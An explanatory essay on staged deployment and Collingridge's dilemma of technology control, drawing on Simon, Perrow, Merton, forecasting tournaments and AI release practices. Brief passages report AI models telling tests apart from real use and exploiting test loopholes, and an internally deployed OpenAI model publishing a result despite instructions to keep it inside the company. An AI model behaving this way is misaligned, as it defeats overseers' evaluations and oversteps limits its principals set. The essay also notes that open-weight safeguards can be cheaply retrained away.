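# Trial and error and staged deployment when a technology's consequences cannot be foreseen

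## What are trial and error and staged deployment, and what problem do they answer?

Trial and error is a way of making decisions under uncertainty. People try something, see what happens, and then keep, change or drop it. Staged deployment applies this idea to the release of a technology. The maker of a new product first gives it to a few users, watches what happens, and then decides whether to let more people have it. Drug companies test a medicine on a few dozen volunteers before they test it on thousands, and some software companies send an update to one phone in a hundred before the rest. AI developers now release many of their strongest models in a similar way.

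The practice addresses a timing problem. Companies and governments have to make the biggest decisions about a technology (whether to build it, who may have it, what rules to set) before anyone has seen what it does in wide use. By the time its effects are visible, people depend on it and changing course is slow and expensive. The technology scholar David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the version policymakers face with AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing before release only partly closes this gap, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and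 exploit loopholes in the tests. At least 700 million people a week were using the leading AI systems when the report was written.

### Deciding, releasing and building in steps

"Trial and error", "staged deployment" and "iterative deployment" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Evidence that one of them works is not necessarily evidence that the others do.

Trial and error is the general method, and it applies to a tax or a chess opening as well as to a machine. It requires an attempt, some way of noticing the result, and the freedom to do something else next time. The steps don't have to be small. A company that releases a new product to everyone at once and fixes whatever breaks is also using trial and error, though its trials and errors are large.

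Deployment means putting a model to real use, whether the users are the developer's own staff, selected outsiders or the public. Staged deployment means widening access to one product in steps and deciding before each step, based on what earlier users found, whether to continue. A company short of servers might admit 10,000 new users a week until everyone is in, but that would not be staged deployment, because what earlier users found would not affect whether the company admitted more.

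A gate is the decision point between two stages, together with the evidence a developer needs to pass it. That evidence may be test results or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" level, the requirement applies during development, so a gate can apply even to a model that nobody plans to release. OpenAI's leadership judges what is sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group.

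A gate between stages is of little use if the developer cannot refuse to proceed, and a later stage is much safer if the developer can return to the one before. Rollback means withdrawing a release and restoring the earlier version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes something close to it. Staff had limited, monitored use of a model built to work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations (its tests before a group of users receives a model) had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The model had also posted a result on a public site despite instructions to share it only inside the company, and this was harder to reverse. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people had already read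 it and used the method in their own work.

In iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, the best way to prepare was to practice by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities called for. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

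Staged and iterative deployment can occur separately. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text-generating model, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied potential harms with outside partners in the meantime (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). This was staged deployment of a single product, and OpenAI now cites its initial caution over GPT-2 as an example of the older view. A company could also release every model to the whole public on its first day and still deploy iteratively, if it applied what it learned from each model to the next.

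After two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and other models, starting in June 2020, OpenAI reported that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone would have. OpenAI also earned money from this policy, so its general claim deserves some skepticism. Its admission that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most is more persuasive. That admission is weaker evidence on whether lessons from one model hold for a much stronger one, and OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later systems.

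### The steps of access for an AI model

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Who can use the model depends on who has the weights and who is allowed to send requests to the computers that run it.

| Step | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research use | The people who train and test it | Yes, at once |
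| Internal deployment | The developer's staff, and sometimes other AI systems inside the company | Yes, but the work it has done remains |
| Selected partners | Outside testers or customers whom the developer has chosen | Yes, while the weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Paid or public access through the developer's servers | Anyone who accepts the terms and, where there is a charge, pays | Yes, but at a growing cost to those who depend on it |
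| Open weights | Anyone who can download the file and find hardware to run it | No |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows the same broad order, from research in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) to internal deployment and then external deployment. A model need not reach the last stage, and a developer can skip stages. Solaiman arranges similar levels along a gradient from fully closed to fully open. As release becomes more open, the developer loses control over misuse, but outside researchers can better audit the model and power is less concentrated in a few rich companies. Stopping at an early stage therefore has drawbacks, even when it is safer.

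Internal deployment is the step that outsiders see least. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public release, and that a company may keep a model internal for its whole life. Internal deployment is also not clearly separate from research use. For example, Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training.

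The number of users is a poor measure of how small a trial is, because a model may have the most power to act at the internal stage, when it has the fewest users. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal research system might also be able to run code on company servers and modify production systems, which an external chatbot cannot do.

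For the partner step, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a release that begins with a small, selected group who use the model over the internet. The developer can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption. If the developer gives partners the weights instead, it has to trust each of them with the file. Even a plan to hold the weights back for a time can fail, because a leak or theft can move a model from any step straight to the last one. In 2022 Stability AI offered access to its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, they leaked 12 days after that first release.

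With paid or public access, the developer still runs the model on machines it controls. Customers use it through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. The developer can watch for risky activity, limit how fast requests come in and close accounts. It could also technically retire the model within hours, but it might not do so after thousands of businesses have built products on it.

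Open weights are parameters that anyone can download. Full open source would also include the training data and code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*. They write that a developer who wants to withdraw an open-weight model has "no undo button". People can copy and redistribute the file indefinitely, and anyone who has it can retrain the model at little cost to disable its safeguards. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model. A licence that forbids certain uses helps only to the extent that someone can enforce it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible, and for that reason treats misuse of these models as a shared international concern.

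Running a freely downloadable model can require expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. This limits who can run the model for a time, but the barrier is weak because people can rent the hardware or use a personal computer to run a small model trained to imitate a strong one. The developer does not regain control in either case.

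### What a staged release adds

A developer could try to settle everything by analysis beforehand. They would list the hazards, test for each one, fix what the tests find, and release the product only when no hazard on the list remains. When this works, nobody is harmed while the developer learns, and there seems to be no alternative when a single failure would be unbearable. But the list includes only the hazards somebody thought of. At the other extreme, the developer could release everything at once. This brings both the benefits and the information soonest, because many people are trying many things. But a fault then reaches all of them before anyone notices it.

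Suppose a kitchen supplies lunch to 40 schools with 300 children each, and wants to switch to a more nutritious bread from a new bakery. A laboratory can check the bread for allergens and a dietitian can review the recipe, but neither is likely to discover that the loaves turn stale by the second sitting and that the children throw most of them away. If the kitchen needs ten school days to notice, it will serve 120,000 bad lunches if it switches every school at once, but only 3,000 if it starts with one school while the old baker continues to supply the other 39.

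If the new bread is good, starting with one school means that children at the other 39 go without it for ten days, or 117,000 lunches. Let *p* be the chance that the bread is bad, *h* the harm from a bad lunch and *g* the gain from a good one. Assume that one school is enough to reveal the fault and that switching back is instant and free. Then starting with one school is better when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *g*. With a one-in-ten chance of bad bread, a bad lunch would have to do more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. That condition is hard to meet, so a kitchen in this position might reasonably switch every school at once.

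The calculation changes if going back is slow. Say the old baker closes after losing all 40 schools, and the kitchen needs another 100 school days to find a replacement. A mistake made everywhere at once now lasts 110 days instead of ten, while starting with one school still means waiting ten days. Starting with one school is now the better choice even if a bad lunch does slightly less harm than a good one does good, because the break-even ratio of harm to benefit falls from nine to about 0.8. Much of the benefit of a staged approach therefore comes from keeping the old baker in business.

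This approach assumes that a trial at one school will reveal the fault. If the kitchen had chosen a school with a single early sitting, the bread would have been fresh and the trial would have looked like a success. A ten-day trial at any school would also miss a dietary deficiency that takes two years to develop. AI developers face harder versions of these problems. A few hundred chosen testers may behave quite unlike the public, and some harms build up slowly. The kitchen could also return to its earlier supplier, but a developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them. Under what conditions can learning from use replace foresight?

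## Why are the consequences of a complex technology hard to foresee?

Designers usually can't work out a technology's effects beforehand, so they have to learn about them from use. The reasons involve the people making the prediction, the technology itself, and the people who will use it. More effort helps with some of these difficulties but does very little for others.

### What a fully rational chooser would have to know

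Economic theory traditionally assumed a decision-maker who knows the options and picks the best one. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), asked what such a person would need. They would have to know their options, every outcome that each option could lead to, and the probability of each outcome. They would also need a value for each outcome, on a scale that lets them compare any two. For each option *a* they would then multiply the probability of each outcome *s* by its value, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total:

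*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*ₐ(*s*) × *V*(*s*)

Simon points out that this scheme does not account for "unanticipated consequences". An outcome that nobody has listed has no assigned probability or value, so it is left out of the sum however large it is. He also found no evidence that people can do these calculations in any complex situation. In chess, for example, he estimated that there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a game. When he looked only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he had fewer than 100 to examine.

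This shortcut is an example of satisficing, which means deciding what is good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard. Someone selling a house could in principle calculate the best price to hold out for each day, but would need almost complete information about the odds of every later offer. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price, watches what buyers offer, and adjusts. Satisficing is part of the wider idea of bounded rationality, which is that people make decisions with limited information, attention and ability to calculate.

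Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes the trade-off that complexity creates for analysts. They can find the best answer for a simplified world or a good enough answer for a more realistic one. A risk assessment that gives exact probabilities for forty listed hazards may be an example of the first approach, and a regulator can learn nothing from those probabilities about a hazard that isn't on the list.

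Satisficing makes choices manageable, but it doesn't reveal an option's unknown outcomes. The house seller can at least see the offer, while a regulator who finds all the known effects of a new pesticide acceptable may still overlook one that nobody has thought of. Simon notes that one way to learn an option's outcome is to choose it and experience the result, just as an animal doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. This is trial and error, and it works well with cheese because a bite risks so little.

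### Parts that interact

A complex technology can have too many combinations of parts for an analyst to check them all. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, so a system with 30 parts has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If each combination takes an hour to check, one engineer needs about eleven working weeks for the pairs and about two more years for the triples. The 27,405 groups of four would take over 13 years. These figures assume that each part can go wrong in only one way. If each can go wrong in three ways, there are 3,915 pairs of faults and 109,620 triples.

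Most of these combinations are harmless, and there is some evidence that engineers can find many of the dangerous ones without checking every combination. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, the risk analyst Woody Epstein relays his colleague Herb Hecht's findings on failures in well-tested software. Combinations of rare conditions were a prominent cause of the failures that remained after testing. But all the software that failed under three rare conditions together also failed under two, though perhaps less severely, and three quarters of the software that failed under two also failed under one. Testing pairs of conditions would therefore have revealed a weakness in every program that failed under three, though not necessarily how severe its worst failure would be.

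In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow identifies two properties that make a system most exposed to surprises of this kind: interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that the designers did not anticipate and the operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

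A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are simple enough that engineers can understand a failure even when they cannot stop it. A university's parts interact in unexpected ways, but they are loosely coupled, so somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher, and the dean can put off a decision. Perrow was most worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. He argued that accidents there are "normal", meaning rare but an inescapable part of the system.

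His main case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed together. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but the combination produced correct readings that misled them. Following their training, they cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

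Perrow excludes Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak, the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill from his theory, attributing them all to large, avoidable mistakes. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a reply from safety researchers, accepts that complex systems are difficult but calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic about dealing with them. Perrow partly agrees, noting that most systems that start out complex and tightly coupled become simpler or looser over time, as air traffic control did when controllers could separate planes into narrow routes. How predictable a system is therefore depends partly on its design, though a more predictable design may be less efficient.

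### Motives, and people who react

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gives five causes for why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody intended, and only some of them are a lack of knowledge.

The obvious reason is ignorance. The designers of the Three Mile Island reactor, for instance, had not imagined that pockets of steam could cause the operators to receive misleading information. Another is error, by which Merton mainly meant habit, or assuming that what worked before will work again. A shopkeeper who cuts prices because last year's cut brought in customers may find that a rival has cut prices too.

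He called the third cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. An example from Perrow fits fairly well. A large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. It hired more traders, cut its inspectors, and encouraged the rest to sign up buildings that were too risky. More fires and explosions followed, and the public bore much of the loss.

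Basic values can have a similar effect. Merton's example is Max Weber's account of Protestants who worked hard and lived plainly because they believed it was right, without asking where this would lead. They grew rich, and their wealth gradually led them to give up plain living. A better forecast wouldn't have helped much in either of these last two cases, because the people involved weren't looking for one.

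The last cause Merton gives is that a prediction can change the outcome. Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Workers organised and bargained collectively, partly because of such socialist warnings, and this slowed the process Marx had described.

The consequences of most technologies are hard to foresee because people respond to a new product and to each other, whether or not anyone publishes a prediction. An engineer calculating the wind load on a bridge doesn't have this problem, because the calculation doesn't change the wind. American power companies adopted a reactor design from the navy, where it was smaller and safer, and scaled it up to save money, to a size that Perrow considered unsafe. A correct safety assessment of the navy's reactor would have been a poor guide to the power companies' version.

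Misusers have an even stronger reason to adapt, since they lose access if a developer recognises the misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups who spread their work over several companies' models, which makes it harder for any one developer to see the whole operation. Others manually removed the dashes that readers associate with AI writing before publishing, as IT Brew (2025) reported. A forecast of how much misuse a company will catch can therefore be right when it is made and wrong a few months later, because misusers adapt once the company starts catching them.

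### How well people have predicted

These are reasons to expect bad forecasts, but checking actual forecasts is better. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

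Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
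| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times, so one such surprise proves little. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although they aren't independent, because general progress in language models would raise all four results.

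A planner can't correct for this by expecting more of every technology, because the same forecasters expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Short-run accuracy was unrelated to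 people's views about the long-run risks, so a government can't use it to decide whose warnings to believe.

Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey covering several AI tests. The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on two other tests, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Epoch AI guesses that some respondents failed to continue the existing trend on Cybench. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the 2025 forecasters underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion. So they predicted what the models could do better than they predicted how customers and the public would respond. This is only one year's evidence, but it is what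 one would expect if people's reactions are harder to predict than technical progress.

The institute's newer expert panel, LEAP, asks about events as far off as 2040, so many of its forecasts will take years to score. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025. It asked whether AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040. One outcome can't show whether 60% was a good estimate, because neither outcome would be surprising at those odds.

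The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panel members' forecasts, made nine months apart, of AI's impact by 2040. On a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Most people moved by less than a point, and the changes don't measure how accurate the forecasts are. Still, a policy that depends on a forecast for 2040 should probably allow for that forecast to change.

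### What OpenAI feared from GPT-3 and what it saw

A developer has to think of the questions as well as answer them, whereas forecasters in a tournament are given theirs. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives an unusually direct comparison of what the company expected with what it found.

OpenAI had worried most about influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It also expected people to use Codex, its code-writing model, to produce malware. It built its rules and detection methods around these fears. But it then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

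As one precaution, OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce at once, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on violations of its policies. The company came to think that short posts, which amplify misleading content or draw attention to it, might be the greater danger. OpenAI had assumed that new campaigns would use the same method as past ones, which is close to what Merton meant by error.

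The original fears had some basis. In January 2023 a report by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere predicted that language models would "likely transform online influence operations", according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023). By October 2025 OpenAI was describing a likely Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban, and accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware. Its February 2026 report covered a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, along with romance scams and fake law firms, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). The misuse OpenAI feared did occur, though it came later, and alongside more kinds of misuse, than the company's first precautions assumed. A list of banned accounts isn't enough to tell whether language models have transformed influence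 operations.

The 2022 comparison is also incomplete because OpenAI could report only the misuse it detected. Medical spam is easier to spot than careful propaganda, so some of the misuse OpenAI feared may have gone undetected.

### Were the effects foreseen and ignored?

A sceptic might say that this explanation excuses designers too easily, because somebody often did foresee the harm. Three Mile Island is a good test of this objection, since Perrow presents it as an accident that nobody could have prevented, but his own account contains evidence against that claim.

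Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* describes a memo in which Michelson, an engineer at another utility, explained how operators might see pressure rising in one part of the reactor, cut back the cooling water, and so damage the core. The nuclear regulator had the memo by November 1977, and the reactor's manufacturer had it eleven months before the Three Mile Island accident. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had made this mistake in September 1977, but did no damage, partly because the plant was running at about 9% of its capacity. Engineers at the manufacturer then spent months asking colleagues to warn other plants, but the company did not send the warning until after the accident, when it did so quickly.

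Perrow replies that the warning stands out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them. His argument is fair for Michelson's memo, which was one hypothetical analysis among many, but much weaker for the Ohio incident, where the mistake had occurred, the manufacturer's own engineers had understood it, and a letter would have cost almost nothing.

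The sceptic is right about part of the accident, because people had foreseen the operators' mistake and the manufacturer failed to act. But nobody seems to have foreseen the exact combination of four failures, and even an operator who had read the warning would have had to recognise that it described this situation. Some harms described as unforeseeable happen because people ignored early warnings, and better prediction would not prevent those.

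### Kind, size and timing

People may not know what kind of effect a technology will have, how large it will be, or when it will come. OpenAI's account of GPT-3 includes examples of all three. The company hadn't anticipated some kinds of misuse, and it underestimated how common others would be. With influence operations, it seems to have been wrong mainly about the timing and the method.

Better forecasting can help most with the size and timing of a technology's consequences. When a quantity already has a history, continuing the trend is hard to beat, and the Cybench miss suggests that some forecasters could improve by doing this more consistently. Combining many people's estimates also helps. Forecasts are also becoming cheaper. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 AI systems competed on 297 questions, and the best came close to professional human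 forecasters. A regulator could soon afford to ask about thousands of possible harms and update the answers every week. But forecasts of timing can still be far off when progress is fast. Both groups in the earlier tournament had thought the olympiad result of 2025 very unlikely to come that soon.

Forecasting is least useful for unknown kinds of effect, because someone has to write a question before anyone can estimate the probability of an answer. A wider group of people can add questions, and a developer can revisit possibilities it once dismissed as too unlikely. Epstein thinks the main value of a formal risk assessment is what people learn while building it, rather than the final number. But an analyst in 2020 could have obtained accurate forecasts about GPT-3 and propaganda without ever asking about medical spam. OpenAI learned how common medical spam was after it gave people access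 to the model.

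## Why is a technology hard to control once its harms are visible?

Learning what a technology does is useful only if someone can still change it. OpenAI could close the accounts of the medical spammers it found, but a city that learns its cars are making people ill can't simply take the cars away. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is the best-known attempt to explain why control becomes difficult. Collingridge also proposed a response, which people who cite him often leave out.

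### The dilemma of control

Collingridge never wrote his dilemma out as a formal argument, so Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, did it for him. Together with the two conditions that Collingridge starts from, it goes roughly like this:

1. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about the effects and must be able to change the technology.
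2. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so.
3. Late in its life, they know the effects, but change has become expensive and slow.
4. Every technology is either early or late in its life.
5. So people either can't control a technology, or can control it only slowly and at great expense.

His example is the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Now everyone can see the problems, but the changes are hard to make.

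The weakest step in this argument is the claim that every technology is either too new for its effects to be known or too established to change easily. There may be a period in between when people know something about the effects and can still act on it, and Croy thinks many technologies, perhaps most, are in that period. It lasts longer if knowledge grows faster than dependence on the technology. A staged release is meant to lengthen it by revealing the effects among a few users before many people rely on the product.

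### How dependence grows

Collingridge used the word "entrenchment" for growing dependence on a technology. It happens partly because other technologies are adapted to the first. Once people have built roads, petrol stations and houses to suit the car, changing the car means changing those too. *Momentum*, an essay on technology studies, describes how private cars in the United States led developers to build remote suburbs and led cities to dismantle public transport. The dense cities that buses and trolleys once served no longer exist, so Americans who want to give up driving may need denser towns as well as buses.

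Money already spent also makes a harmful technology harder to replace. Suppose a polluting chemical plant costs £100 million to build, lasts 20 years and costs £6 million a year to run. Ignoring interest, that comes to £11 million a year. If a cleaner process would cost £10 million a year in total, a company that has built nothing would save £1 million a year by choosing it. But a company that has already built the polluting plant can't recover the £100 million, so switching would raise its yearly costs from £6 million to £10 million.

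Users also develop habits and skills that they would have to change if the technology did, and companies and officials acquire an interest in keeping it. *Entrapment in large technology systems* points out that large systems need legal, organisational and political commitments, because nobody would risk investing without them. Some entrenchment is therefore unavoidable in such systems. But the same commitments can keep an inferior technology in use long after people should have abandoned it, especially when its producers are close to the state.

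With leaded petrol, interests seem to have mattered more than ignorance. People had known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned of the health effects at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, when companies were first marketing the fuel widely. Countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and an international agreement started Europe's phase-out in 1998. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, one scientist, Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Experts had plenty of relevant knowledge in 1925 but couldn't get their way, whereas Collingridge's argument makes the early problem sound like a lack of knowledge.

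### Decisions that people can correct

Most attempts to escape the dilemma have tried to improve prediction, which Collingridge thought was hopeless. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people make progress by exposing errors in their theories, because they can never prove the theories true. Collingridge likewise argued that nobody can show in advance that a decision about a new technology is right, so people should choose decisions that are corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, and if the mistake's harmful effects are small and easy to eliminate.

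A simple formula shows what this involves. If a decision turns out to be wrong, its cost is roughly

*M* + *e* × (*d* + *r*) + *c*

where *M* is the cost of monitoring, *e* is the harm per month, *d* is the number of months it takes to discover the mistake, *r* is the number of months it takes to correct it, and *c* is the cost of the remedy. Collingridge called *c* the control cost. The response time is *d* + *r*. When the whole sum is small, so that being wrong makes little difference to the final result, he described the technology as insensitive to error.

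Careful monitoring does little good when the response is slow and expensive. Suppose a fault does £1 million of harm a month until it is fixed, and nobody notices it for the first six months. Leaving out the cost of monitoring, the mistake costs £9 million if the maker can fix it in one month for £2 million, and £266 million if the fix takes five years and £200 million. Halving the time to discovery would save £3 million in both cases, which is a third of the total for the quick fix but about 1% of the total for the slow one.

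Collingridge recommended keeping options open. A country that has several ways of generating electricity can drop one that turns out badly. When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because there is less to lose by abandoning it.

Energy planning was one of Collingridge's main examples of how a technology becomes hard to control. Planners who fear a shortage make high forecasts of demand and build large central power stations to meet them. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it. Demand rises, the forecast looks correct, and the planners repeat the process. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Genus and Stirling explain that because the planners thought of error as a failure to supply enough, another large station looked safer than smaller local plants or more efficient use of energy.

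David Collingridge identified four signs that a technology will be inflexible: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital, and depends on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Each of these features can save money while things go well. Large units, for example, often produce output more cheaply. But if the decision was wrong, all four make the response slower or the remedy more expensive.

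### Can anyone judge the price of flexibility?

Collingridge admitted that keeping a technology corrigible usually means giving something up. Croy's main objection is that nobody can tell whether the sacrifice is worthwhile without making some of the predictions that Collingridge had ruled out.

Suppose a power company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can build one large station for £1 billion, which takes ten years, or ten small ones for £120 million each, which take two. It has to order the large station now, but can wait until year eight to order the small ones. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost £200 million more. If the company needs only half as much, it can build five small stations for £600 million and save £400 million. If spare capacity is worth nothing, the small stations are the better choice when the chance of lower demand is more than one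 in three.

Collingridge argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing anything about the future. The company can do that in this example, since it knows that two years is less than ten. But it also needs some idea of whether the chance is above or below one in three, and it can't learn that from the design of the power stations.

I think there is a partial answer to this objection.

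The company only has to know how often forecasts of this kind have been badly wrong, which it can learn from old forecasts without predicting its own demand. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge wanted people to learn from past decisions of a similar class, so his approach may require less foresight than Croy supposes. Past cases don't help much with something really new. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody expected the pollution and the instruments didn't exist.

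Croy notes that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment. He would require only that some of the options under development be corrigible. This is much weaker than Collingridge's rule of avoiding any decision that people can't take in small steps. Genus and Stirling see a similar difficulty with climate change, where small steps may add up to a large change, but perhaps not in time.

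### Who does the controlling?

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first is that a technology moves in a line from research to the market, with an early stage and a late one, though Collingridge isn't specific about when either begins. The second is that the knowledge people need is factual knowledge of consequences. The third is that somebody outside the process, such as a government, controls the technology.

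They doubt that these assumptions fit modern research, much of which has a practical purpose from the start. People can debate that purpose before there are any consequences to measure. Such a debate would help when a project's aim is objectionable, but it would have done little about medical spam, which was never part of OpenAI's purpose for GPT-3.

Whether the controller is inside or outside the developer matters more for AI, because a developer can change a model on its own servers far more easily than a government can. But the developer may also have the most to lose from a change. Collingridge thought competition made this worse, because rivals put their effort into improving one design and stop exploring alternatives.

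Genus and Stirling think that Collingridge's account of power is incomplete. He said that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto, and he studied cases in which the people affected had no part in the decision. But he didn't explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people could influence a decision against powerful opponents. This gap affects his definition of a corrigible decision, because the people harmed by a mistake may not be the ones who pay to correct it. With leaded petrol, the industry bore most of the cost of a remedy, while the fumes harmed anyone who breathed them. A company can sometimes correct a mistake cheaply even though it has permanently harmed other people.

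### Where control has worked

Experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma suggests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews about forty years of mostly environmental and safety risks and asks whether people had enough knowledge and control in each case.

Many of the successes involved new technologies with familiar kinds of harm. A new factory process may be hard to understand, but if it releases a known pollutant, regulators already know how to measure and limit it. Regulators often acted late, and governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up. Still, this qualifies Collingridge's own example, because regulators could reduce exhaust emissions without demolishing the suburbs. A technology can be deeply entrenched as a whole while its most harmful part remains fairly easy to change.

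Nuclear power is a more surprising success, since Collingridge considered it the strongest example of his dilemma. Parson accepts that its risks are hard to calculate, but argues that control has been unusually strong. There are few plants, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Engineers could therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly which failure to expect. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and he uses an estimate that about 4,000 more people will die early from cancer. By comparison, coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

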